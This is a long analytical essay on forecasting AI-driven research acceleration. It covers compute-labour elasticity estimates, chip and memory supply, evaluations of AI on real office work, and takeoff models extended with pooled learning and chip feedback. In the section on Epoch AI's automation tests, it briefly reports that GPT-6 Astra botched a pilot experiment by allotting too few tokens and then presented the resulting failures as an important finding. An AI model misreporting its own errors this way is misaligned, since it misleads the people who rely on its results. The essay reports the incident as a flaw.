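F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ), the mixture of labour and compute that Davidson and Houlden use.

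Suppose that labour and compute count equally (γ = 0.5) and both start at 1, so that *F* is also 1. Labour then rises to 100 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 2, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.5, and

F = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and

F = 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 1.98

Adding the same number of researchers multiplies research effort by thirty in one case and by slightly less than two in the other. The table gives the effort for more values of σ.

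| Elasticity σ | Labour doubles | Labour rises 100-fold | Labour rises a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 88 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 250,000 |

Whenever σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can pass. The ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 512 when σ is 0.9, so an elasticity slightly below 1 would rule out unlimited growth but still allow research to speed up for a long time. The elasticity is hard to measure because doubling the labour has about the same effect whatever the elasticity is, as the first column shows. Only a large change in labour would reveal which row of the table is right.

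Duplicated work makes the pace of research rise less than *F* does. With λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research 5.5 times as fast when σ is 2 and 1.4 times as fast when σ is 0.5.

### What four AI companies bought

The most direct attempt to measure this elasticity is by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They first put the formula above into the research equation and ask when AI that can do all of AI research would cause explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips. In the notation used earlier, the conditions are:

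- λ > β if σ is above 1, the same condition as in a model without experiments
- (1−γ)λ > β if σ is exactly 1
- β < 0 if σ is below 1, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as research advances

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion. So in their model, software alone can produce explosive growth only if σ is at least 1.

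They estimate σ from what companies buy when prices change. A company that wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost will use more of whatever has become cheaper. If *H* is the number of staff, *w* the wage and *r* the price of a unit of compute, the cheapest combination satisfies

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant

If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, the company uses about three times as much compute per employee when σ is 0.5, ten times as much when σ is 1, and a hundred times as much when σ is 2. The slope of the line relating compute per employee to relative prices, with both on logarithmic scales, is therefore an estimate of σ.

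The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and each of the 27 observations is one company in one year. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, wages from company accounts and job listings, and compute prices from the rental cost of chips. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training its models, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

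This method gives a σ of 2.58, so labour can easily make up for scarce compute. However, the calculation treats an operation of computing as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. Researchers often need to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the best ones, since what works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, which replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

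E = x × (research compute) / (training compute)

The factor *x* allows for learning from smaller models. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, *x* is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

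The two versions disagree because computing got cheaper while full-size experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of an operation falls tenfold while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. A company with the same budget can buy ten times as much computing, but a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. In the first version, companies buy much more of something that has become cheap, which indicates easy substitution. In the second, they keep spending on something whose price has risen faster than wages, which indicates that they cannot do without it.

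Neither estimate is within two standard errors of 1, so the main uncertainty is which version is right. The second is closer to how AI research works, and if the first were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. But the second also has worse data. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute throughout, so the number of experiments never changes in their data, and the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers responded to prices, after allowing for the size of training runs. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to research rather than final training runs or serving users.

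The data also stop before AI did much research, and nobody has yet observed a company whose research labour rose a hundredfold while its chips stayed the same. AI researchers might be better than people at learning from small experiments, which would raise *x*. Increasing *x* tenfold has the same effect on *E* as increasing the number of chips tenfold, so AI labour could then make up for scarce chips even if the second version is right.

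### Weak links in past automation

Economists call tasks *weak links* when the elasticity between them is below 1, so that the scarcest task limits output, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, examine how much weak links have mattered in the United States since 1950. (This is the same Charles Jones who introduced the research equation.)

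In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do any given task, and a firm switches to the machine once it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines keep improving while people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti find that the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. From 1950 to 2023, a gap of 3 points makes a machine nearly nine times as productive relative to a worker as it was at the start.

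They then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. About 87% of the growth in productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would not have happened. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stops raising productivity, because the tasks left to people limit total output. This suggests that the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does the ones it has already taken over.

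Jones and Tonetti also use the model to forecast growth, with automation in research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, yearly growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth reaches a singularity, but not until about 2060. In both forecasts, growth speeds up slowly until AI takes over the last weak links.

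These results are more reliable as an account of the mechanism than as dates. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below 1, citing earlier evidence rather than estimating it themselves. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call "heroic". Past automation also cannot show how fast AI will take over tasks, because one AI model can take on work in many occupations at once, whereas a combine harvester could not learn to drive a lorry.

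Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to individual fields of research. He argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. For example, suppose AI performs a share *s* of the tasks, is *p* times as productive at them as people are, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. Research then speeds up by a factor of

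1 / ((1−s) + s/p)

which has the same form as Amdahl's law. If AI does half the tasks and is ten times as productive, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Making AI a thousand times as productive raises this only to 2. If AI does 99% of the tasks, the same improvement in AI raises the speed-up from 9 to 91. A field such as cancer treatment, where patients and laboratories do much of the work, may therefore gain little from more intelligent AI at a time when software design gains a great deal.

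### Chips and the agents they can run

How much a shortage of compute holds back research also depends on how fast companies can get more. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth is slowing from this very high rate: capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 estimate put growth over the latest year at 2.6-fold. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that rate continued, total capacity would soon grow 2.5-fold a year too, because new chips quickly provide more capacity than all the older ones combined.

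Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of these chips to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the same year that their computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. His estimate uses an index that counts memory and the connections between chips as well as operations per second.

Memory matters because a chip has to fetch the model's weights and everything in the copy's working memory each time it writes another token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the effect for a trillion-weight model running on all the Blackwell-generation chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000, which is typical of a long task for an agent. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that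 is enough for about 570 million copies on short requests and 14 million on long ones.

If the annual growth rates of 4.6-fold and 2.6-fold both continued for three years, companies could run 97 times as many agents but would have only 18 times as much computing capacity for training and experiments. AI labour would become plentiful relative to compute even if nobody improved the algorithms. If the elasticity is high, companies could use nearly all of that labour, but if it is low, many of the agents would wait for experiments to finish. The 4.6-fold rate covers a single year and may not set a trend, since one new generation of chips with better memory can raise it for a while. In May, Epoch AI expected long-run growth of 3.4-fold a year.

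Memory is also one of the parts in shortest supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025; factories could have made more processors. Because memory sets the limit, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many chips manufacturers can make from projected memory shipments through 2027. It concludes that two years' production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Even the lower figures would let AI agents work more hours than all the office and professional workers in the United States, if there is enough work they can do.

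A leading AI company can temporarily expand its computing power faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year. If the three companies started with a quarter of the total and all grew at that rate while the total grew 2.6-fold a year, they would be using all of the world's AI compute after a little over three years. After that, they could expand only as fast as chip production allowed.

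### Kaplan on algorithms and chips

AI models may not have improved because of growth in chips. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has seen figures that outsiders have to guess. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

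This supports the forecasters who focus on software, but it does not show that chips are unimportant. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if companies use most of their extra chips to find better algorithms and relatively few to train larger models. Recent progress would then have come from both labour and experiments, and Kaplan does not separate their contributions.

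His figures do matter for Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which experiments need more compute as the largest training runs grow. If a company can reach the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations while its research compute keeps rising, it can run more near-frontier experiments each year. The bottleneck would then ease without any change in the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu took their training compute from public estimates. If those estimates were also too high for earlier models, by a margin that grew over time, companies could have run more experiments in the later years than the calculation assumes.

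### Whether AI can do Epoch AI's work

Most AI tests are weak evidence of whether employers would pay for AI to do a person's work, because their designers choose tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI tried models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, and staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

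An editor would have rejected or returned every one of these pieces of work, so a person still has to find and correct the mistakes. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that AI can replace 65% of the staff. Some of the mistakes are also hard to spot. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues found that AI generally did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgement.

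Epoch AI repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capability. But the test makes AI look less useful than it is. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the first round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If the designers remove each task that AI masters, the score can stay low while AI takes over more of the work. A test for forecasting should keep and count those tasks.

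These results suggest that AI will replace labour in steps. A model that improves from 65% to 95% on a task saves some time, but a person still has to review its work. Once it reliably reaches 100%, the employer can stop paying a person for that task. Revenue from replaced labour may therefore lag behind AI's ability for years and then rise quickly as many tasks pass the threshold at about the same time. However, Epoch AI is a small research organisation, so its tasks are better evidence about office work than about nursing or construction.

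Whether AI replaces people depends on its price as well as its ability. GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where the best models should be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and AI research itself. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that many tasks elsewhere in the economy already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2. Replacing people in those tasks depends on cheaper models, and better ones would change little. Because of its choice of fields, GDPx is a good guide to where AI will earn the most money but a poor guide to how much of the economy AI can take over.

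### How much faster AI research has become

AI research is the only field where someone has measured a speed-up of the whole process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. The estimate is unusually well informed because METR's evaluators had access to internal data. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

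The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This is the constant-elasticity formula with σ = 1. If AI makes each researcher more productive, every experiment becomes more valuable, so the company has a reason to buy more compute. AI would have to multiply research labour by 3.5 to double the pace with labour alone. If research compute also doubled, doubling labour would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own contribution falls below half when the extra compute is counted separately.

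Spending figures make this plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research compute grew at the same rate, that growth alone would make research 1.9 times as fast each year, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. However, if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still caused the increase indirectly. METR and Tadepalli may therefore disagree more about what to attribute to AI than about what happened.

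Neither of them has measured the elasticity, σ. Doubling labour while the number of chips stays fixed raises research effort by about 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2 (first column of the table). The margin of error in METR's estimate is much wider than that difference.

Other measures have different weaknesses. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Researchers' spending on AI is easier to verify. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. This shows that researchers are finding more work for AI, but not how much each extra dollar of use adds.

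Changes in code output provide some evidence of whether coding can substitute for other work. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every line of code needs a fixed amount of thought and discussion. If coding became instant, they could at most double their code output, because the other work would fill all their time. Kwa uses this kind of argument to interpret Anthropic's reports of much higher code output. If output far more than doubled, that would mean code had partly replaced other work, for instance because a team now tests ten ideas quickly instead of debating which one to try. The extra code could also be less useful, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

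### Employment and labour's share of income

Figures on jobs and wages are a poor guide to how many tasks AI can do, even though they come out regularly and cover the whole economy. If tasks are weak links, people who lose one task to AI move to the remaining ones, which become more valuable. Employment can then stay high until AI has taken over nearly all tasks. And a rise in unemployment may come from a recession or high interest rates rather than AI.

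Labour's share of national income can mislead in the same way. Jones and Tonetti describe earlier work by Benjamin Jones and Liu in which automation raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, while improvements in the machines lower it. Improvements lower it because when a task becomes very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, even if they use more of it. The two effects can cancel out, so labour's share can hold steady during a great deal of automation. A large and lasting fall would be much better evidence of substitution, especially in industries that use AI heavily, but it would probably come too late to help a forecaster.

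### Observations that would settle the disputes

Resolving the dispute about experiments requires a case in which AI labour rises sharply while research compute does not. An AI company could create such a case by giving some teams ten times as many AI researchers as others but the same compute budget for experiments. If labour and compute have equal weight, the larger teams' research effort would be 4.3 times as high with σ = 2 but only 1.8 times as high with σ = 0.5. The company would have to judge the teams by improvements that hold up in a full-size model, because counting papers or lines of code would favour the larger teams.

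With better data, economists could also repeat Whitfill and Wu's study without the assumption that weakens it most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their AI research is done by AI. With both figures from several companies over several years, economists could see whether the companies with the most AI labour per chip make the most progress. They should also track the size of the smallest experiments that still predict how a large model behaves, because scarce chips would matter less if that size steadily fell.

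The main thing to watch in the dispute about financing is whether AI revenue pays for more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the buildout still depends on other money. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Most of that cash comes from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping.

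GATE and the innovation-network model both assume that higher output pays for more AI hardware. If this holds, the capacity added each quarter should start to grow faster than 2.5-fold a year as revenue rises. If memory factories cannot expand fast enough, the extra money will mostly raise the price of memory, and the number of chips will grow no faster than before. Revenue might also level off while AI still falls short of an employee's standard on most tasks, in which case growth is limited by the tasks AI does poorly rather than by the supply of chips. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster would need to track chip volumes, memory prices and the number of tasks on a fixed list of real tasks that employers let AI finish without human review.

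## How to put these advantages into a forecasting model

Forecasters have equations for most of the advantages of AI systems, but they have usually added these advantages to their models one at a time. The table compares eight models, including the eight-parameter model from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The newest, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), treats AI research as a collection of tasks.

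| Model | Chip stock grows with AI's success | AI replaces labour outside research | Pooled learning | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Yes | Yes | No | Some, for new hardware |
| *GATE* | Yes | Yes | No | Building chips quickly costs more |
| Davidson and colleagues' network model | Yes | Partly, through higher output | No | No |
| Davidson and Houlden's model | No, fixed | No | No | No |
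| Tadepalli's model | No, fixed | No | No | No |
| METR's eight-parameter model | No, preset path | No | No | No |
| AI Futures Model | No, preset path | No | No | Time to train each new model |
| Li and colleagues' model | No, fixed | No | No | Fixed delay |

None of the eight models includes pooled learning. Steinhardt's estimate of 2,500 years of learning a day does, but it has no equation that turns experience into further progress. Many models also still set the chip supply in advance. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), for example, the world's computing capacity doubles every six months whatever AI achieves.

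### Where each advantage enters

The model starts from the research equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), where AI labour is *L* = *C*·*A*. Copying and speed both raise *L*, but λ applies only to the number of copies.

Copies that share a plan and a memory waste less effort than human colleagues, which raises λ, but identical copies also tend to have the same ideas, which lowers it. We can estimate the second effect with Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula for shared errors if we assume that ideas overlap as errors do. With ρ = 0.1, far below the 0.906 they measured, 10 copies are equivalent to 5.3 independent thinkers, 100 to 9.2 and 1,000 to 9.9. Going from 10 copies to 20 has the same effect as λ = 0.39, while going from 100 to 200 has the same effect as λ = 0.06, so a single constant λ doesn't fit. A forecaster could use a high λ for carrying out experiments, which copies can divide among themselves,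 and a lower λ for deciding which experiments to try, with the lower one falling as the number of copies grows.

Pooled learning needs a new variable. Let *E* be the stock of experience that all copies share. If experience makes each copy more productive, AI labour becomes

L = C·A·E^η

With η = 0.4, for example, ten times as much experience makes each copy 2.5 times as productive. The stock grows as copies work:

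dE/dt = (C·A)^γ

Here γ is the exponent in Patel's power law.

Hardware accumulation turns *C* from a fixed number into another stock that grows:

dC/dt = κ(C·A)^φ

The constant κ sets how fast the industry can build chips. The exponent φ measures how strongly AI labour raises chip production, through the money it earns and the work it does in the supply chain. With φ = 0.2, ten times as much AI labour raises yearly chip production by 58%.

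Labour substitution outside research has no separate term because it works through the other two equations. As AI takes over more jobs, it earns more money for chips and gains experience of more kinds of work. φ is 1 in Erdil and Besiroglu's economy, where AI does all the work and investors can buy as many AI workers as they can afford, and close to 0 if AI does only a few jobs.

The equations for *E* and *C* should use the AI labour that companies have deployed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which existing capabilities change the economy. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect diffusion to keep pace with it, while those who expect a rapid one think diffusion could lag behind. A lag would weaken both pooling and chip feedback, because undeployed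 AI systems can't learn from customers or earn revenue.

Pooling also changes how serving customers affects research. *Agreements Have a Clock* divides compute among customers, capability research and safety research, so compute used for customers is lost to research. In the extended equations, compute used for customers also generates experience. Suppose a company gives a share *x* of its compute to research and the rest to deployment. In the long run, its research labour is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*)^(ηγ), which is highest when *x* = 1/(1 + ηγ). With ηγ = 0.2, a company that cared only about research would deploy a sixth of its compute even if customers paid nothing.

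### A worked example

The following example uses assumed values. It keeps the shares of compute for research and deployment constant, so they affect only the constants in the equations.

Write *g* for a growth rate, so that *g*(*A*) is the percentage growth rate of *A*. Growth is on the border between slowing down and speeding up when every growth rate stays constant. The growth rate of the chip stock is κ(C·A)^φ / C, which stays constant only if (C·A)^φ grows exactly as fast as *C*:

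φ[g(C) + g(A)] = g(C), so g(C) + g(A) = g(A)/(1−φ)

In the same way, the growth rate of experience stays constant only if *E* grows exactly as fast as (C·A)^γ:

g(E) = γ[g(C) + g(A)] = γ g(A)/(1−φ)

AI labour is the product of *C*, *A* and *E*^η, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

g(L) = g(C) + g(A) + η g(E) = g(A)(1+ηγ)/(1−φ)

Dividing the research equation by *A* gives g(A) = δ L^λ A^(−β). This stays constant only if λg(L) = βg(A), because the extra labour then exactly makes up for the greater difficulty of new ideas. Substituting for g(L) and cancelling g(A) gives the border. If labour grows faster than that, growth is explosive, so the condition is

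λ(1+ηγ)/(1−φ) > β

Let λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8. For pooling, let η = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, so that ηγ = 0.2. For chip feedback, let φ = 0.2. For the table, suppose that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year in every case and that *E* and *C* already follow their long-run paths.

| Case | Left-hand side (must exceed 0.80) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency after ten years |
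|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 15% longer | 95 times the start |
| Pooling | 0.72 | 5% longer | 340 times the start |
| Chip feedback | 0.75 | 2% longer | 590 times the start |
| Both | 0.90 | 3% shorter | 3,700 times the start |

Progress becomes explosive only when a model includes both pooling and chip feedback. The two reinforce each other, because more chips run more copies, which collect more experience. If only one is added to a software-only model, progress still slows down, so a forecaster who tests them separately might conclude that neither matters much.

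For a trajectory forecast, the size of the exponents matters more than whether they cross the threshold for explosive growth. In the combined case, efficiency would reach infinity only after 31 years, and some limit would surely have applied by then. Chip feedback alone never produces explosive growth, but after ten years it leaves software six times as efficient as in the baseline.

The condition becomes easier to interpret when rearranged:

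(λ/β)(1+ηγ) + φ > 1

Pooling multiplies the returns to research, and chip feedback adds to them. In the example, pooling raises the returns from 0.75 to 0.90, and chip feedback adds 0.2, which gives 1.1. Without pooling, the condition is the same one that Davidson and colleagues found for two research fields, if AI does all the software research and chip designs don't improve. As φ approaches 1, any positive returns are enough, as in the fully automated economy of Erdil and Besiroglu.

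### Combining the example with estimated returns

Tadepalli's model is a more realistic starting point for the returns. He objects that when *L* is a simple count, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

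He therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Suppose that a 1% rise in *A* increases efficiency by ε% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, progress on fixed chips keeps accelerating only if both of these are above 1:

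- efficiency returns = λε/β
- capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more of the work, but the same compute is split among more tasks, so each task gets little of it.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns using METR's time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work people still do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency returns, he compares how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen with how fast AI companies have hired researchers. This gives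 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too poor to support such an estimate. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the simulations.

The efficiency returns play the same part as λ/β in the worked example, so pooling and chip feedback would change how often they are high enough. If the simulated values follow a log-normal curve, which fits the range he reports, the shares are roughly these:

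| Case | Efficiency returns needed | Share of simulations that have them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 56% |
| Pooling | 0.83 | 72% |
| Chip feedback | 0.80 | 75% |
| Both | 0.67 | 86% |

The shares have all the weaknesses of his data, and the values for pooling and chips are assumptions. But they show that modest feedback can move a forecast from roughly even odds to a high probability, at least for efficiency. Neither form of feedback, as modelled here, improves capability. Adding chips does not enable AI to do a task that only people can do, but pooling experience might. If so, a forecaster should let *E* raise both the share of tasks AI can do and its productivity.

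### Adding a minimum generation time

In the worked example, every improvement immediately helps with the next one. If improvements instead take effect only at the end of a round, and each round lasts at least six months, then growth cannot be singular, by Ord's theorem. It can still be explosive, under the same condition as before. In the combined case, the number of digits in *A* eventually grows by about 7% each round.

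The minimum would make little difference to this example for a long time. The doubling time starts at a year and falls to six months only after about 16 years, when software is nearly three million times as efficient as it was at the start. The continuous equations are a reasonable approximation until the doubling time gets close to the length of a round.

The minimum generation time matters much more when progress is already fast. If software efficiency doubled every month, the continuous equation would predict a 64-fold improvement in six months. But if researchers had to work with the same AI systems for all six months, their progress would stay at its initial rate and efficiency would rise only about fivefold. Forecasts of a very rapid software explosion therefore need an explicit generation time, which forecasts of slower growth over decades can often omit.

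Doubling times cannot replace generation times in a model. As Ord points out, a loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, though their generation times differ. The doubling time can also shrink towards zero while the generation time stays fixed, if each round brings a larger gain than the last. Growth is then explosive but not singular, and someone who tracked only the doubling time could mistake it for singular growth.

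*GATE* has no generation time for training. It adds compute to the largest training run continuously, on the grounds that training budgets grow so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total. This is a good reason to count compute this way, but it doesn't make an unfinished model available for research. The paper argues more convincingly that developers can deploy early versions of a model while training continues, so the useful generation time may be shorter than a full training run.

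Each equation also needs its own delay, because updates to a shared model can take hours, new models take months and chip factories take years. Chip feedback would arrive well after the software improvements that funded it. A fixed delay in the chip equation postpones the acceleration but doesn't change the condition for explosive growth. A forecast could reasonably ignore most of φ over the next two years, but not over the next fifteen.

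### Experience that runs out

The equation for *E* assumes that there is always more to learn. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) instead describes experience as the probability that a learner has already mastered whatever situation comes up. For a group, this can mean the probability that at least one member has mastered it, or that every member has. The difference between these two probabilities measures how much the group could gain by pooling its members' experience.

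For example, suppose each copy has mastered a random 1% of all situations. Among 100 copies, the chance that at least one has mastered a given situation is 63%, and among 1,000 it is above 99.9%. The chance that all of them have mastered it is practically zero. Pooling what 1,000 copies have learned could therefore give each of them mastery of nearly every situation, but another 1,000 copies would add almost nothing. If all the copies had mastered the same 1%, pooling would add nothing.

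Forgetting lowers the limit on how much a learner can master. In the same paper, a learner that masters unfamiliar situations at rate *w* and forgets them at rate *u* levels off at knowing a share *w*/(*w* + *u*) of all situations. If the rates are 20% and 5% per period, the learner never masters more than 80% of them.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so with this definition *E*^η soon stops growing. Pooling then gives progress a large but temporary boost, and the condition for explosive growth goes back to λ/(1−φ) > β. In the worked example, the combined case would fall from 0.90 to 0.75, and growth would eventually slow down. The power law is a better description if new situations keep arising, for instance because each advance in research raises new problems. Which of the two applies probably depends on the occupation, so a careful model would have several stocks of experience.

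*GATE* acknowledges that leaving out data could make its forecasts of automation too early, and suggests adding data as an input that complements compute. The formula *L* = *C*·*A*·*E*^η instead multiplies its inputs, so more chips can always make up for a lack of experience. If the elasticity of substitution between data and compute is below 1, a shortage of either holds back progress. Pooling experience would then help most for AI systems that have plenty of chips and little practice.

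### Abilities that are not extra labour

All these equations still convert an advantage into an equivalent number of researchers. This conversion doesn't work for abilities that no number of people could match, such as a built-in sense for computer programs.

Tadepalli's model solves only half of this problem. In it, weak researchers can't substitute for a strong one on tasks they are unable to do, however many of them there are. But the model includes only tasks that people can do, and on each task an excellent result counts the same as many adequate ones. An AI system with better research taste than any person is therefore represented only as a more efficient worker. He notes that, as a result, his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste.

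*GATE* has a related weakness because it measures all algorithmic progress as effective compute. The paper notes that one improvement may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, while another lets AI do new tasks but saves hardly any compute. It does not model the two separately because nobody understands well enough how they are related. The single number also leaves out limits on parallel work. The paper cites research suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely restrict training runs somewhere above 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations, however many chips a company owns.

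A forecaster could represent a new ability as a higher ceiling on *A*, or as a sudden change in β, since the ability might make a whole class of ideas easier to find. Either change is easy to add to the model, but we have no past case to use in estimating its size or date. It is probably most honest to run the model with and without the change and publish both results, rather than include an unstated guess in *L*.

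### No agreed scale for intelligence

A forecaster can define *A* if it measures efficiency, but there is no agreement on what a measure of intelligence should capture. Most AI tests measure what a system can do, but Ord notes that the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. A system could score well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

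Even researchers who agreed on how to rank AI systems would still have to choose a numerical scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, which looks slow beside the exponential curves of other fields. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Strength is also a valid measure, and by that measure the same programs have improved exponentially.

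The choice between measuring a quantity and measuring its logarithm affects any statement about explosive growth, because a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm doesn't. The choice matters less for singular growth, because if a quantity passes every limit by some date, so does its logarithm.

However, some measures reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord considers the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. That time rises without limit as the system approaches perfect reliability on a set of tasks, and it becomes infinite when the percentage of correct answers reaches 100. He thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect performance on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be uncreative or slow to learn. Also, the longest tasks in METR's test take people only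 16 hours, so METR cannot use it to measure much longer horizons.

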